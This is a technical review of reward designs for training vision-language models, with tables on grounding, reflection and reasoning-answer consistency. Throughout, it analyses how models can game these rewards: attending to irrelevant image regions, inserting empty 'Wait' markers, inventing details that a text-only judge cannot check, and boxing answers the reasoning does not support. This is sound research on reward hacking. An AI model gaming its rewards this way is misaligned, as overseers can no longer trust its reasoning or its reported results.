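| Model | Base algorithm | Without PAPO | With PAPO | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | GRPO | 47.9 | 49.9 | 2.0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | GRPO | 58.8 | 61.7 | 2.9 |
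| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | DAPO | 52.4 | 55.2 | 2.8 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | DAPO | 55.0 | 63.2 | 8.2 |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | GRPO | 46.8 | 49.3 | 2.5 |

The improvements of 4.4–17.5% in the paper's abstract are relative. The largest, 8.2 points in absolute terms, comes from the DAPO run on the 7B model. The baseline for that run collapsed late in training and finished below ordinary GRPO, so much of the gain is due to the collapse. The other gains are between two and three points. For the 7B model with GRPO, more than half of the gain comes from a single counting benchmark, where accuracy rose from 73.9% to 89.8%. Without that benchmark, the gain would be 1.3 points. It makes sense that such a method would help with counting, since the answer is hard to guess without the picture.

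Wang and colleagues also found 30.5% fewer perception errors with PAPO than with GRPO. Perception errors are a closer measure of grounding than accuracy is, though they were counted only in responses with wrong answers.

Tian and colleagues tested the released 7B PAPO model on their six benchmarks, where it averaged 54.2, compared with 51.6 for their own GRPO model and 56.0 for VAPO. But the models came from different training set-ups, and VAPO's developers ran the comparison.

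### Rewarding attention to the image

Since forgetting shows up as falling attention, one could reward attention directly. Tian and colleagues tried the simplest version, replacing VAPO's quiz with a reward for the average share of attention on image tokens. The average score was 51.8, practically the same as GRPO's 51.6, and scores fell on MathVerse and Geometry3K. They point out that a model can attend heavily to the image without using it well, and that continually raising the share may disrupt what the model has already learned.

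Qian, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitive Pivot Points and Visual Anchoring*, reward attention to the image only where they think the model needs it most. They found that false statements about the image cluster around words like "however" and "therefore", where the model is unsure how to continue. They measure this uncertainty by entropy, which is near 0 when one next token is almost certain and about 1.1 when three are equally likely. They write that over 70% of hallucinations follow high-entropy moments, but in their detailed analysis, that figure is the share of transition words with high entropy. They also found that attention to the image separated true from invented words most clearly in the middle layers, 11 to 20.

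Their method, V-STAR, checks the attention in those layers at every token where the entropy exceeds a threshold. The token scores 0.4 if the share of attention on the image is high, 0.2 if it is moderate and 0 otherwise, and the reward is the average over all such tokens. If a rollout has four uncertain tokens, two with high attention, one with moderate and one with low, it earns (0.4 + 0.4 + 0.2 + 0) / 4 = 0.25. V-STAR ignores attention that falls on too few image tokens, so the model can't earn the reward by attending to a single patch. A smaller bonus rewards attention to the image across the whole response.

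A model could attend strongly to all three bars of the chart and still read 30 where the chart shows 40. It could also get the reward by attending to the title or an empty corner, because the reward doesn't depend on which part of the image gets the attention. GRPO can't set attention directly. It only makes some texts more likely than others, so the model may learn to write words that tend to go with high attention, such as "the bar on the left". Because the reward is an average, a response with one uncertain moment and high attention gets the full 0.4, just as a response with ten would.

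### Paying for the word "wait"

The other part of V-STAR deals with reflection that has no effect. Qian and colleagues observed that when a model writes something like "Let me check", its attention to the image often doesn't increase. The model reflected on its own after only 4 of 63 high-uncertainty transitions, and when they prompted it to reflect, it corrected itself in 8 of 72 cases.

To teach the model to reflect, the program sometimes inserts an instruction to do so after a response that contains a transition word. The model continues writing, and the program then deletes the instruction so that the training text reads as if the model had paused to reflect on its own. If the final answer is right, the program saves the text as an example for imitation training.

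The reflection reward gives the model 0.4 for using a natural marker such as "Wait". Since rewarding a word encourages the model to repeat it, Qian and colleagues attached three conditions. The program must have inserted the instruction in that rollout, the marker must appear one to three times, and the middle-layer attention to the image, averaged over a fixed number of tokens after the first marker, must reach the moderate threshold. They call this a lightweight format reward and say it doesn't measure whether the reflection improved the answer.

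These conditions rule out a response full of "wait" and a marker without attention to the image. The model can still add two more markers that nothing checks. The text after the marker also doesn't have to say anything new, so the misread response could repeat its false readings after a "Wait" and earn the full 0.4.

The rewards also apply to wrong answers. This matters less for questions with numerical answers, because a wrong answer earns 0 and a right one earns 1. The attention and reflection terms add at most 0.8, not counting the bonus for attention across the whole response. For text answers, the outcome reward depends on how many words match the reference. If the reference is "the blue car", the answer "the red car" gets 0.67. With both terms in full, it gets 1.47, which is more than the 1 a correct answer gets without them.

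Qian and colleagues tested the two parts separately on Qwen2.5-VL-7B. MMHalu is a hallucination benchmark with its own scale, on which higher is better.

| Training | MMEval-Pro | MMHalu | Geometry3K | RealWorldQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.6 | 3.50 | 59.2 | 68.8 |
| Answer reward | 71.3 | 3.81 | 62.4 | 69.7 |
| Attention reward | 72.9 | 3.92 | 67.3 | 71.7 |
| Forced reflection | 72.8 | 3.99 | 67.0 | 71.6 |
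| Both | 73.6 | 4.12 | 68.9 | 72.6 |

On Geometry3K, the attention reward by itself adds 4.9 points over the answer reward, and forced reflection by itself adds 4.6. Together they add 6.5, so their gains overlap considerably. The attention result conflicts with Tian and colleagues' finding that rewarding attention barely helps. Qian and colleagues may have got a different result because they concentrated the reward on uncertain moments and middle layers, but they didn't test this with a run that rewarded attention evenly.

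The table doesn't isolate the marker reward's effect, because forced reflection also includes the inserted instruction and the imitation training on correct answers. Qian and colleagues do show that the reflections are more than a verbal habit. Attention to the image now drops before a reflection and rebounds after it, GPT-5 rated the language as no less natural, and responses on MathVision were shorter than those of competing models. But the model is rewarded for this rebound, so the rebound doesn't show whether the model sees anything on its second look that it missed on its first.

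### Paying for new information

*Reflect to Inform* (Lv, Liu and colleagues, 2026) introduced Visual Re-Examination (VRE), which is meant to reward a second look at the image only if it adds something. The model writes its reasoning, then a separate reflection, then its answer. A text-only model, Qwen2.5-72B, acts as the judge and counts the reflections that meet two conditions. The text must show an attempt to look at the image again, and this attempt must produce new information from it that helps to solve the problem. The reflection reward is 1 if at least one reflection qualifies. In the total reward, the answer has a weight of 0.6, the reflection 0.4 and the format, which can only lose points, 0.4.

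Like CogniRoute's judge, this one can't see the image, so it can't check whether a new detail is true. On the bar chart, a reflection that reports a nonexistent fourth bar for 2024 would sound more informative than one that correctly confirms the three heights. A wrong answer with a convincing reflection earns 0.4 and a right answer with an unconvincing one earns 0.6, so the gap between right and wrong can shrink to 0.2, a third of its normal size. A judge that could see the image could check the detail, but it would share vision-language models' leniency towards nearly correct captions.

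One of Lv and colleagues' own examples illustrates the problem. The question is which year had the highest wage on a chart, and the model lists the yearly figures and correctly picks 2019. In its reflection, the model then notes that 2019 is slightly higher than 2018 and claims that it hadn't considered this before, although the figures were already in its reasoning. Lv and colleagues present this as a reflection that enriches the reasoning. Their training data encourage the pattern, because the prompt for questions that the model always gets right calls for more visual detail without changing the direction of the argument.

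In another example, a geometry problem, the model's reflection repeats that a triangle has a right angle. The model then calculates a diameter of 10, adds that the actual length is 10√2, and gives that as its answer, which is correct. Lv and colleagues describe the reasoning as broken and contradictory. After a further round of imitation training, the model identifies that its lengths contradict Pythagoras' theorem and corrects the calculation, using mathematics rather than the image.

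To show that the reflections contain new information, Lv and colleagues measured how unexpected they were to the model by averaging −log p over their tokens, where p is the probability of each token given the preceding text. VRE's reflections scored 1.08 and a competing method's scored 0.66. Reflections that repeat earlier sentences score low on this measure, but a reflection that describes an invented fourth bar would score high, because the earlier text gives the model no reason to expect it.

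VRE improved accuracy at every stage of training. V*-Bench, in the table, tests whether a model can find small details in large images.

| Stage | V*-Bench | MathVista | MathVerse | ChartQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 76.4 | 68.2 | 49.2 | 83.7 |
| Imitation of its own reflections | 80.1 | 69.2 | 49.6 | 87.8 |
| Reinforcement learning | 83.8 | 71.0 | 52.5 | 88.7 |
| Second round of imitation | 84.3 | 71.2 | 53.1 | 88.8 |

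Lv and colleagues credit the reflection reward with the jump in MathVerse scores during reinforcement learning. But the answer reward started at the same stage, and training with an answer reward alone also raises mathematics scores. They report no run with only the answer reward, so the reflection reward may have contributed most of the gain or very little. Performance peaked at about 100 training steps and collapsed after 150, which they attribute to over-optimization of the reward.

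## Checking that the reasoning leads to the answer

In one geometry example from the last section, a model calculated a diameter of 10 but then gave the correct answer, 10√2. The response went wrong between the last step and the answer, so a closer look at the image wouldn't have fixed it. Checking whether the reasoning leads to the answer is easier than checking grounding, because the judge only has to read the text. Nobody needs to list facts about the image, and a language model without vision can be the judge.

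### Accuracy rises while agreement falls

Jia and colleagues measured how agreement between the reasoning and the answer changes during answer-only training. They trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B with GRPO, sampling eight rollouts per question, and tested it on 500 problems from each of five benchmarks, three in mathematics and two in general reasoning. A judge model extracted the reasoning's conclusion and the boxed answer and compared them, ignoring harmless differences such as a missing unit.

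The share of inconsistent responses rose from 6% at step 60 to 19% at step 140, when training ended. About two thirds of these had a wrong final answer and received no reward. The other third, 6.2% of all responses, had a correct answer that the reasoning didn't support. Jia and colleagues subtract this share from accuracy and call the result reliability-conditioned accuracy. It was 47.3% before training and 47.4% after, while ordinary accuracy rose from 49.0% to 53.6%. Nearly all of the apparent gain therefore came from correct answers that the reasoning didn't support. Stopping earlier would have given a better result, because reliability-conditioned accuracy peaked at about 51% between steps 20 and 30.

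The mismatch grew on both types of question in the test. On multiple-choice questions it rose from 5.9% to 20.4%, typically because the model reasoned to one option but boxed the letter of another. On open-ended questions it rose from 1.8% to 14.7%, where the model tended to derive one result and box a different one without deriving it.

The size of the effect varies a lot, however. When Jia and colleagues trained the model on GSM8K, a set of arithmetic word problems without images, inconsistency fell from 5.0% to 3.4% and accuracy on the image benchmarks still rose. The multimodal run in that comparison ended with 8.2% inconsistent responses and 49.9% reliability-conditioned accuracy. It apparently used the same starting model and training data as the run that ended at 19% and 47.4%, and Jia and colleagues don't explain the gap. If it is ordinary variation between runs, a difference of two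 or three points between methods is weak evidence that one is better.

### Three ways to score the reasoning

Jia and colleagues compared three rewards that could counter this drift, and added each to the answer reward with a weight of 1.

One came from a process reward model, which is trained to mark each step of a solution as right or wrong. As *InternVL3* (2025) describes it, such a model receives the image, the question and the first step, then the later steps one at a time. After each step, it gives a probability that the step is correct, and the solution's score is the average over all steps. Developers often use these models to choose the best of several responses from a model that has already been trained. *Training Vision-Language Process Reward Models for Test-Time Scaling in Multimodal Reasoning* (2025) reports that choosing responses with its models improved every system tested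 on the MMMU benchmark. Jia and colleagues used the seven-billion-parameter version as a training reward.

The other two rewards came from gpt-oss-20b, a language model from OpenAI, which received only text. For one reward, it read each response alone, wrote a short assessment and gave a score between 0 and 1. For the other, it read all the correct responses to a question together and ranked them, allowing ties.

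| Training | Accuracy | Correct but inconsistent | Reliability-conditioned accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.0 | 1.7 | 47.3 |
| Answer-only reward | 53.6 | 6.2 | 47.4 |
| With process reward model | 49.1 | 2.3 | 46.8 |
| With judge scoring each response alone | 53.8 | 1.5 | 52.3 |
| With judge ranking correct responses | 55.9 | 1.2 | 54.7 |

The process reward model kept the mismatch low, but the trained model was no more accurate than the untrained one. Jia and colleagues think the responses moved away during training from those the process reward model had learned to judge. This problem is smaller at test time because the model writing the responses no longer changes.

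The design of the reward may also have contributed. Because the score is an average, one false step among ten lowers it by only a tenth. In the paper's formula, the process reward model receives the reasoning without the final answer, so switching answers at the end doesn't lower the score. The model also scores rollouts with wrong answers, so a wrong answer whose steps all pass gets a reward of 1, the same as a correct answer whose steps all fail.

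When the judge scored responses one at a time, training removed most of the mismatches, but accuracy was almost the same as with answer-only training. Ranking the responses reduced mismatches and raised accuracy.

### Turning a ranking into a reward

Suppose K rollouts in a group have the correct answer. For rollout i, let b_i be the number of correct rollouts in lower tiers and c_i the number of others in its own tier. Its raw score is

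s_i = (b_i + ½ c_i) / (K − 1)

The scoring works like a round-robin tournament. A rollout gets one point for a win and half a point for a draw, and its score s_i is the total divided by the number of opponents. The ranking reward is s_i minus the mean score of the correct rollouts.

For example, suppose four correct rollouts are ranked with A in the top tier, B and C tied below it, and D at the bottom. A beats all three opponents and scores 3/3 = 1. B and C each beat D and draw with each other, so each scores 1.5/3 = 0.5. D scores 0. Subtracting the mean of 0.5 gives rewards of +0.5 for A, 0 for B and C, and −0.5 for D. The mean is always 0.5 because each comparison awards one point in total, whether it is a win or a draw. The ranking therefore moves reward from weaker to stronger correct responses without changing their total.

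With the answer reward added, A earns 1.5, B and C earn 1, and D earns 0.5. If the other four rollouts in the group of eight are wrong and earn 0, the group's mean is 0.5 and its standard deviation is about 0.56. The advantages are +1.79 for A, +0.89 for B and C, 0 for D and −0.89 for the wrong answers. Answer-only training would have given all four correct rollouts an advantage of +1. The ranking stops the update from reinforcing D, though D still scores higher than a wrong answer. It also produces nonzero advantages when all eight answers are correct, unless the judge declares a complete tie.

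Jia and colleagues tried three other formulas for turning ranks into rewards. Reliability-conditioned accuracy stayed between 53.2% and 54.7% across all four formulas, so the choice of formula matters little.

They attribute ranking's advantage over separate scores to the judge applying one standard when it reads the responses together. To test this, they ran both judges four times on the same 500 questions, with eight rollouts per question. The average variance of a rollout's reward was 0.026 with separate scores and 0.016 with ranking. Part of that difference may come from the reward rule, because a wrong rollout always gets a ranking reward of 0. If the average includes wrong rollouts, their zero variance lowers it no matter how inconsistent the judge is.

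Unlike the judge that scores each response separately, the ranking judge receives the reference answer and rewards only correct rollouts. Under separate scoring, a wrong answer with polished reasoning can earn almost as much as a correct answer with poor reasoning. Jia and colleagues didn't test separate scoring on correct rollouts only, so some of ranking's 2.4-point lead may come from ignoring wrong answers. Ranking also needs only one call to the judge per question instead of eight.

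### What a text-only judge cannot check

The judge that scores each response alone is told that the problem may include an image it can't access. Its prompt instructs it not to count a detail in the reasoning as an error if the detail could plausibly come from the image and the text doesn't contradict it. Without this instruction, the judge might mark down every visual observation as unsupported. With it, the judge won't penalize a misreading of the image that sounds plausible, so these rewards can check whether the reasoning is sound and agrees with the answer, but not whether it matches the image.

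The four bar-chart responses from the introduction all answer 30. A careful judge without the chart would rank the misread and cued responses equal first, because both subtract one bar from the other correctly. It would rank the bad-step response, which wrongly assumes that a rise always repeats, below them and the switched-answer response last.

| Response | Raw score | Ranking reward | Advantage |
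|---|---|---|---|
| Misread | 0.83 | +0.33 | +0.94 |
| Cued | 0.83 | +0.33 | +0.94 |
| Bad step | 0.33 | −0.17 | −0.47 |
| Switched answer | 0 | −0.50 | −1.41 |

The update reinforces the response that makes two false statements about the chart and discourages the bad-step response, which reads all three bars correctly. Scoring against Xiao and colleagues' list of reference facts had the opposite weakness, since the bad-step response received the highest reward.

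A ranking judge might sometimes notice a misreading by comparing the responses. Three put the last bar at 70 and one puts it at 60, so the 60 looks suspicious. But the prompt doesn't ask for this comparison, and it would mislead the judge on any chart that most of the responses misread in the same way.

Jia and colleagues describe their method as favouring better-grounded responses, but the judge behind reliability-conditioned accuracy also works only from text, so it counts the response that misreads the image as reliable. The rise from 47.4% to 54.7% shows better agreement and somewhat better accuracy, but not that the statements about the images became truer. Of the three rewards, only the one from the process reward model takes the image into account, and it performed worst.

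A judge that can't see the image can also mark consistent responses as inconsistent. In some multiple-choice problems the options are pictures, and the text contains only their letters. If the reasoning chooses the striped square and the boxed answer is "C", the judge can't tell that these are the same option. Jia and colleagues found such cases when they inspected the judgments by hand. They also found responses that the judge marked inconsistent because the reasoning briefly revised an earlier conclusion. They don't give an error rate.

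### Finding out which answer the reasoning produces

Instead of asking a judge whether the reasoning and answer agree, the training program can feed the reasoning back to a model and check which answer it gives. This resembles the sufficiency test, except that the model still receives the image or video.

*GRPO-CARE* (Chen, Ge and colleagues, 2025) uses questions about what a person should do next in first-person videos of everyday activities. After Qwen2.5-VL-7B received answer-only training, GPT-4.1 judged that the reasoning adequately supported the answer in only 57.9% of responses. In one example, the reasoning suggested moving a ball to the golf tee, but the answer was to hit the ball with a club.

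The reward compares rollouts that have correct answers. For each one, a reference model receives the video, the question and the reasoning, and the program records the average probability this model assigns to the answer's tokens. The program caps each probability at 0.95 and averages them over the correct rollouts. A rollout earns a bonus of 0.5 if its probability is no more than 0.01 below this average. The reference model is a slow-moving copy of the model in training. Every ten steps, its weights become 99.5% of their old values plus 0.5% of the current model's.

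On the bar chart, the reference model might give the answer 30 a probability of at least 0.95 after the misread, bad-step and cued reasoning, and 0.30 after the switched-answer reasoning, which ends in 25. The capped average is 0.79, so the first three responses get the bonus and the switched-answer response doesn't. The first three each have an advantage of +0.58 and the switched-answer response has −1.73, the same values a perfect judge of agreement would give. The test is less effective on easy questions, because the reference model can work out the answer from the image and give it a high probability whatever the reasoning contains.

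Chen and colleagues also removed GRPO's usual penalty for diverging from the starting model, because they think it restrains the long reasoning much more than the short answer. Their ablation separates the effects of the two changes. The three accuracy columns cover familiar kitchens, unfamiliar kitchens, and unfamiliar kinds of activity.

| Training | Familiar | New kitchens | New activities | Consistent responses |
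|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 52.3 | 53.2 | 46.7 | 57.9 |
| No drift penalty | 55.4 | 54.4 | 51.3 | 70.0 |
| No drift penalty, likelihood bonus | 57.0 | 57.0 | 53.4 | 82.4 |
| Reward for a new answer from the reference model | 55.2 | 54.2 | 49.4 | 86.4 |

The main gains are 24.5 points in consistency and 6.7 points in accuracy on new activities. Removing the penalty accounts for about half of the consistency gain and more than two thirds of the accuracy gain. The bonus still improves every measure. In the last row, the reference model writes a new answer from the reasoning, and the reward depends on whether that answer is correct. This produced the most consistent model, but it was slightly less accurate than the model trained with no consistency reward and no penalty. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the randomness of sampling an answer. In the version of *GRPO-CARE* published in July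 2026, they report that the gains carry over to text-only reasoning.

*Answer-Consistent Chain-of-Thought Reinforcement Learning for Multi-modal Large Language Models* (Huang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) presents ACRE, a method for multiple-choice questions. After the model being trained answers a question, the program shuffles the options and has the same model answer again, using the same image and reasoning. The totals below add the consistency reward to a reward of 1 for a correct first answer.

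| First answer | Answer after shuffling | Consistency reward | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 1 | 2 |
| Right | Wrong | 0.9 | 1.9 |
| Wrong | Right | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Wrong | Same wrong option | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Wrong | Different wrong option | 0 | 0 |

The third row makes the biggest difference, because it rewards reasoning that leads to the right option even when the model first picked the wrong one. This was the more common mismatch in Huang and colleagues' data. On MMVU, a video benchmark, 18.4% of responses from an earlier model, Video-R1, had correct reasoning and a wrong answer, while 2.5% had the reverse.

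If the bar-chart question offered 25 and 30 among its options, the switched-answer reasoning would probably lead to 25 the second time. The misread, bad-step and cued responses would all pass the check and earn 2, while the switched-answer response would earn 1.9, which gives it an advantage of −1.73.

Shuffling the options also showed how much the models relied on letters. After imitation training and before reinforcement learning, the model chose the same option again only 5.9% of the time on the TempCompass benchmark and 31.4% on MMVU. Random guessing among four options would match 25% of the time. Huang and colleagues explain that the reasoning often ended with a phrase like "the answer is (C)", and the model copied that letter even though it now labeled a different option. ACRE raised the two rates to 17.3% and 74.6%, compared with 10.4% and 49.8% for ordinary GRPO. A judge that compared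 the reasoning with the first answer also found more agreement between the two under ACRE than under GRPO, as did people who checked 50 examples from each of two benchmarks.

Accuracy rose by an average of 2.2 points on three video benchmarks and 1.5 points on two mathematics benchmarks. Most of the video gain came from MMVU, where accuracy rose 4.8 points, compared with 0.3 and 1.5 on the other two. Huang and colleagues also used MMVU to compare different values for the 0.9 and 0.3 rewards, which probably makes its result look better than it would on new questions. Every setting they tried still scored above ordinary GRPO on MMVU. The second answer, only a few tokens long, increased training time from 4.5 to 5.6 GPU hours.

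Another variant tests whether partial reasoning keeps leading to the same answer. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing the Outcome Reward-based RL Training of MLLMs with Self-Consistency Sampling*, make small changes to the image, cut an initial response partway through and have the model finish it several times. The more the resulting answers agree, the higher the response's consistency score, and low-scoring responses get less weight in the training update. This is meant to reduce the influence of lucky guesses, since a model guessing at random among four options would match its first answer on all three further guesses only once in 64 attempts on average.

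On the bar chart, this method could catch the switched-answer response, because continuations from "70 − 40 = 25" would mostly answer 25. It might also catch the misread response, which the other methods based on repeated answers would miss. If the cut comes after "The 2021 bar is at 30" and the model then reads the second bar correctly as 70, the new answer is 40. But if the cut comes after both false readings, or the model misreads the chart every time, the answers agree and the response passes. The bad-step and cued responses would probably pass too, because continuations of the bad-step response can reach 30 by a valid route, and the cued response's prompt still contains the earlier reader's remark.

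Wang and colleagues added the method to several reinforcement learning algorithms and report accuracy gains of up to 7.7 points with Qwen2.5-VL-7B on six benchmarks. The typical gain is presumably smaller. They also report improvements with a smaller Qwen model and with InternVL3-8B.

### Comparing the two conclusions

The program can also compare the reasoning's conclusion with the correct one, without generating another answer. This is easiest when the answer is a location. *TACO* (Kan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) trains a model to draw a box around an object that a phrase describes. The model gives one box in its reasoning and another as its answer, and the dataset supplies the correct box. The reward is the area that all three boxes share, divided by the total area they cover.

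Suppose the answer box is correct, but the box in the reasoning is the same size and lies half a width to one side. The true box, the answer box and the reasoning box share half a box of area and together cover one and a half, so the reward is 1/3. If the answer had copied the misplaced box, the reward would also be 1/3, so correcting the location only in the answer does not raise the reward. This reward measures grounding as well as agreement, because it compares the location in the reasoning with the true one.

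For ordinary questions, Kan and colleagues use Qwen2.5-VL-32B to score how well the reasoning matches the reference answer, from 0 to 1. In their formula, the model receives the question, the reasoning and the reference answer, but not the image or the response's own answer. On the bar chart, the switched-answer response would lose this reward because its reasoning ends in 25, and the other three would keep it. A response that reasoned to 30 but gave 25 as its answer would also keep it and lose only the reward for the answer.

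The evidence for the consistency reward comes from the location task. On LISA, which requires the model to work out which object a question refers to, adding the reward raised accuracy from 61.2 to 63.2. On three easier sets, the gain was between 0.6 and 1.0 points. The full method reached 75.1 on LISA, but 8.6 points of that came from resizing the images at test time. The reward also destabilized training. Responses grew longer, then length and accuracy both fell sharply, and Kan and colleagues had to skip updates on examples where the model had drifted too far. They report no separate test of the version of the reward used for ordinary questions.

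Running a 32-billion-parameter judge on every rollout takes a lot of compute. In *CORA*, Cao, Lu and colleagues (2026) replace the judge with a small text classifier. They collected about 719,000 responses from training runs and had GPT-5 label whether each response's conclusion matched its answer. They then built a dataset of about 90,000 examples and used 80% of it to train the classifier. The classifier receives the question and the reasoning, followed by a statement such as "The final answer is: 30", and estimates the probability that the reasoning supports the statement. It was right 87% of the time on held-out examples, but only 81% of the time on mathematics, where it accepted about a quarter of the inconsistent responses.

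The classifier would catch the switched-answer response. It would probably pass the bad-step response, because GPT-5's labels depend on whether the conclusion matches the answer, not on the quality of the steps. The classifier never receives the chart, so it also passes the misread response and the cued one.

CORA made Qwen2.5-VL-7B more consistent on all five test benchmarks. On visual puzzles (PuzzleVQA), inconsistent responses fell from 16.3% to 3.4%. Accuracy rose by 0.5 to 1.4 points on four benchmarks and by 4.0 points, from 13.0% to 17.0%, on MathVision. I give the MathVision gain little weight because Jia and colleagues measured 26.2% for the same model without any training, on a sample of 500 MathVision problems. Cao and colleagues limited responses to 512 tokens in their mathematics training, which may have cut long solutions short.

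They also sorted the responses by whether they were consistent and whether they were correct.

| Benchmark | Training | Consistent, correct | Consistent, wrong | Inconsistent, correct | Inconsistent, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MathVision | Answer-only | 9.1 | 30.2 | 1.5 | 59.2 |
| MathVision | CORA | 15.5 | 53.8 | 1.0 | 29.8 |
| PuzzleVQA | Answer-only | 62.6 | 21.0 | 12.9 | 3.6 |
| PuzzleVQA | CORA | 73.6 | 22.7 | 2.9 | 1.0 |

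On the puzzles, most of the increase in consistency came with correct answers. On MathVision, the consistent share rose by 29.9 points, of which 23.6 were wrong answers. A consistent wrong answer may be more useful than an inconsistent one, because a reader has a better chance of finding the mistake. But agreement can clearly improve a great deal while most of the reasoning still reaches the wrong conclusion. (The MathVision figures don't match the paper's main results, which put inconsistency after answer-only training at 15.8%. The main results may leave out responses with no readable answer.)

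Cao and colleagues also tried a stronger judge, replacing the classifier with GPT-4o-mini. On CVBench, a benchmark of visual perception, inconsistency fell from 7.4% to 6.0%. But accuracy was 75.3%, below both CORA (78.2%) and answer-only training (77.8%), and more of the responses were consistent but wrong.

Accuracy can also improve even when the reasoning and the answer still disagree. With CORA, the accuracy of the smallest model, Qwen2-VL-2B, rose from 51.1% to 63.4% on PuzzleVQA, but 99.9% of its responses were still inconsistent, compared with 100% before, so the extra reward didn't teach it to derive its answers.

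One of Cao and colleagues' examples shows how little the reasoning may have to change. The model is asked whether a traffic cone or a trailer is closer to the camera, and the correct answer is the cone. After answer-only training, the model writes that the cone looks smaller and is therefore farther away, concludes that the trailer is closer, but then answers "traffic cone". After training with CORA, it gives the same answer and still writes that the cone looks smaller, but now says that the trailer is farther back and that the cone's size and position suggest it is closer.

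## Combining several reward terms in one training signal

Most of the methods above reward both the right answer and some property of the reasoning. GRPO needs a single advantage for each rollout, so the training program has to combine the rewards, and most programs add them with fixed weights. A small weight keeps a fallible judge from doing much harm on questions the model sometimes gets wrong, but not on questions it always gets right.

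### The weighted sum

In EMO-R3, Fang and colleagues compute

R = 0.8 R_answer + 0.1 R_format + 0.1 R_reflect

where R_reflect is the average of the two checks on the reasoning. With the format correct, the possible totals are:

| Answer | Both checks pass | One fails | Both fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| Wrong | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.10 |

A wrong answer can never outscore a right one because the answer term has more weight than the other two terms combined. V-STAR's reward does not guarantee this for text answers.

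### How a small weight disappears

Because GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation σ, failing a check with weight w lowers a rollout's advantage by w/σ relative to an otherwise identical rollout. The penalty therefore depends on how much the other rewards in the group vary.

| Group of four | Rewards | Advantages | Penalty for one failed check |
|---|---|---|---|
| All right | 1, 1, 1, 0.95 | +0.58, +0.58, +0.58, −1.73 | 2.31 |
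| One wrong | 1, 1, 0.95, 0.20 | +0.63, +0.63, +0.48, −1.73 | 0.15 |
| All wrong | 0.20, 0.20, 0.20, 0.15 | +0.58, +0.58, +0.58, −1.73 | 2.31 |

A failed check in the first group counts as much as a wrong answer, and its penalty is about sixteen times as large as in the second group. *Decomposer* (2026), a paper on turning written music into programs, explains that when a program adds rewards before normalising them, the component that varies most can generally dominate. Only the check varies in the first group, so weighting it at 0.001 would give practically the same advantages as 0.05.

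The penalty grows with group size. A lone failure among n otherwise equal rollouts gets an advantage of −√(n − 1), which is −2.65 for eight rollouts and −3.87 for sixteen. Groups with a single failure also become more common as the model improves, which increases the pressure to satisfy the judge even when it is wrong.

The third group is the mirror image. All four answers are wrong, yet GRPO reinforces three of them because the judge approved their reasoning.

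One remedy is to subtract the mean without dividing by the standard deviation, but this can make a term too weak. It does keep the ratio of sixteen, since a lone failed check gets −0.0375 and a lone wrong answer with approved reasoning gets −0.6. In *GDPO*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) trained a text model with 1.5 billion parameters to call software tools, using a correctness reward between −3 and 3 and a format reward of 0 or 1. With ordinary GRPO, 76% of the model's outputs had the right format. Without the division, none did, and average accuracy was about a point lower.

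### Normalising each reward separately

Liu and colleagues' own method normalises every reward within the group before adding them:

A_k = (r_k − μ_k) / σ_k, then A = w_1 A_1 + … + w_n A_n

A last step normalises A across the whole batch of questions to keep its scale stable. Before that step, with EMO-R3's weights, a lone failed check gets 0.1 × (−1.73) = −0.17 and a lone wrong answer gets 0.8 × (−1.73) = −1.39. The weight now limits the penalty for a failed check even when all the answers are right. This limit weakens if the model has solved nearly every question in the batch, because the last step then scales up the remaining differences.

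In five runs of the tool-calling experiment, the method raised average accuracy from 30.2% to 32.8% and correct formatting from 76.3% to 80.7%. For a three-billion-parameter model, the gains were 1.7 and 0.6 percentage points. These tasks had no images, but *APE* (2026), which trains models to improve prompts for image generators, uses the method when a vision-language model scores several aspects of a picture.

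Vision-SR1 also uses separate advantages, one for the answer and one for the description. Li and colleagues argue that a sum would give a sparse, entangled signal in which the model can't tell which part earned the reward. Leaving out a penalty for drifting from the old model, their loss is

L = −(1/2B) Σ (A_ans log π(first-pass tokens) + A_visual log π(second-pass tokens))

where B is the number of rollouts and π is the model's probability for each token. Both rewards have a weight of 0.5, so a lone insufficient description costs as much as a lone wrong answer. The separation stops the answer reward from drowning out the description, but it doesn't limit the pressure to game the description reward.

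The formula also leaves it unclear which text the sufficiency reward trains. The second pass contains the solver's reasoning and answer, while the description belongs to the first pass. Read literally, the formula gives the description's tokens only the answer advantage and uses the sufficiency reward to train the solver. Li and colleagues say that each reward has a clear path to its own component, so the notation may be imprecise.

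Li and colleagues compare the full method with answer-only training but not with a summed reward, so they can't show that separating the rewards caused the gain. The separation adds almost no computation, since the extra training time comes mainly from the second pass. They estimate that a commercial outside judge could more than double the cost, and that a local one would occupy at least one GPU.

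### Gates in place of sums

A gate pays one reward only if another is high enough:

r_k′ = r_k if r_l ≥ t, otherwise 0

If EMO-R3 gave rewards for its checks only when the answer was right, every wrong answer in the correct format would earn 0.10, however the judge scored its reasoning. The all-wrong group would then produce no update, and the all-right group would be unchanged because every rollout in it would still qualify for those rewards.

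Liu and colleagues tested gates on mathematics problems without images. They first gave a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 1 for staying under 4,000 tokens. The model learned the easier length reward within about 100 steps, while its accuracy dipped. Cutting the length reward's weight from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 changed the share of overlong responses by at most 1.3 points on AIME, a set of competition problems. Only a weight of 0.25 had a clear effect. They then gave the length reward only for correct answers. The table shows averages over five benchmarks, calculated from their results for a seven-billion-parameter model.

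| Training | Accuracy | Overlong responses |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.0 | 54.2 |
| GRPO, sum | 68.3 | 0.9 |
| GRPO, gate | 68.3 | 10.7 |
| Separate normalisation, sum | 68.9 | 0.2 |
| Separate normalisation, gate | 70.3 | 4.9 |

The gate relaxed the pressure to be brief, but it didn't improve average accuracy with ordinary GRPO. It added 1.4 points when combined with separate normalisation, and more than half of that gain came from AIME. The closest evidence for images is Tian and colleagues' VAPO, where relaxing the gate made little difference.

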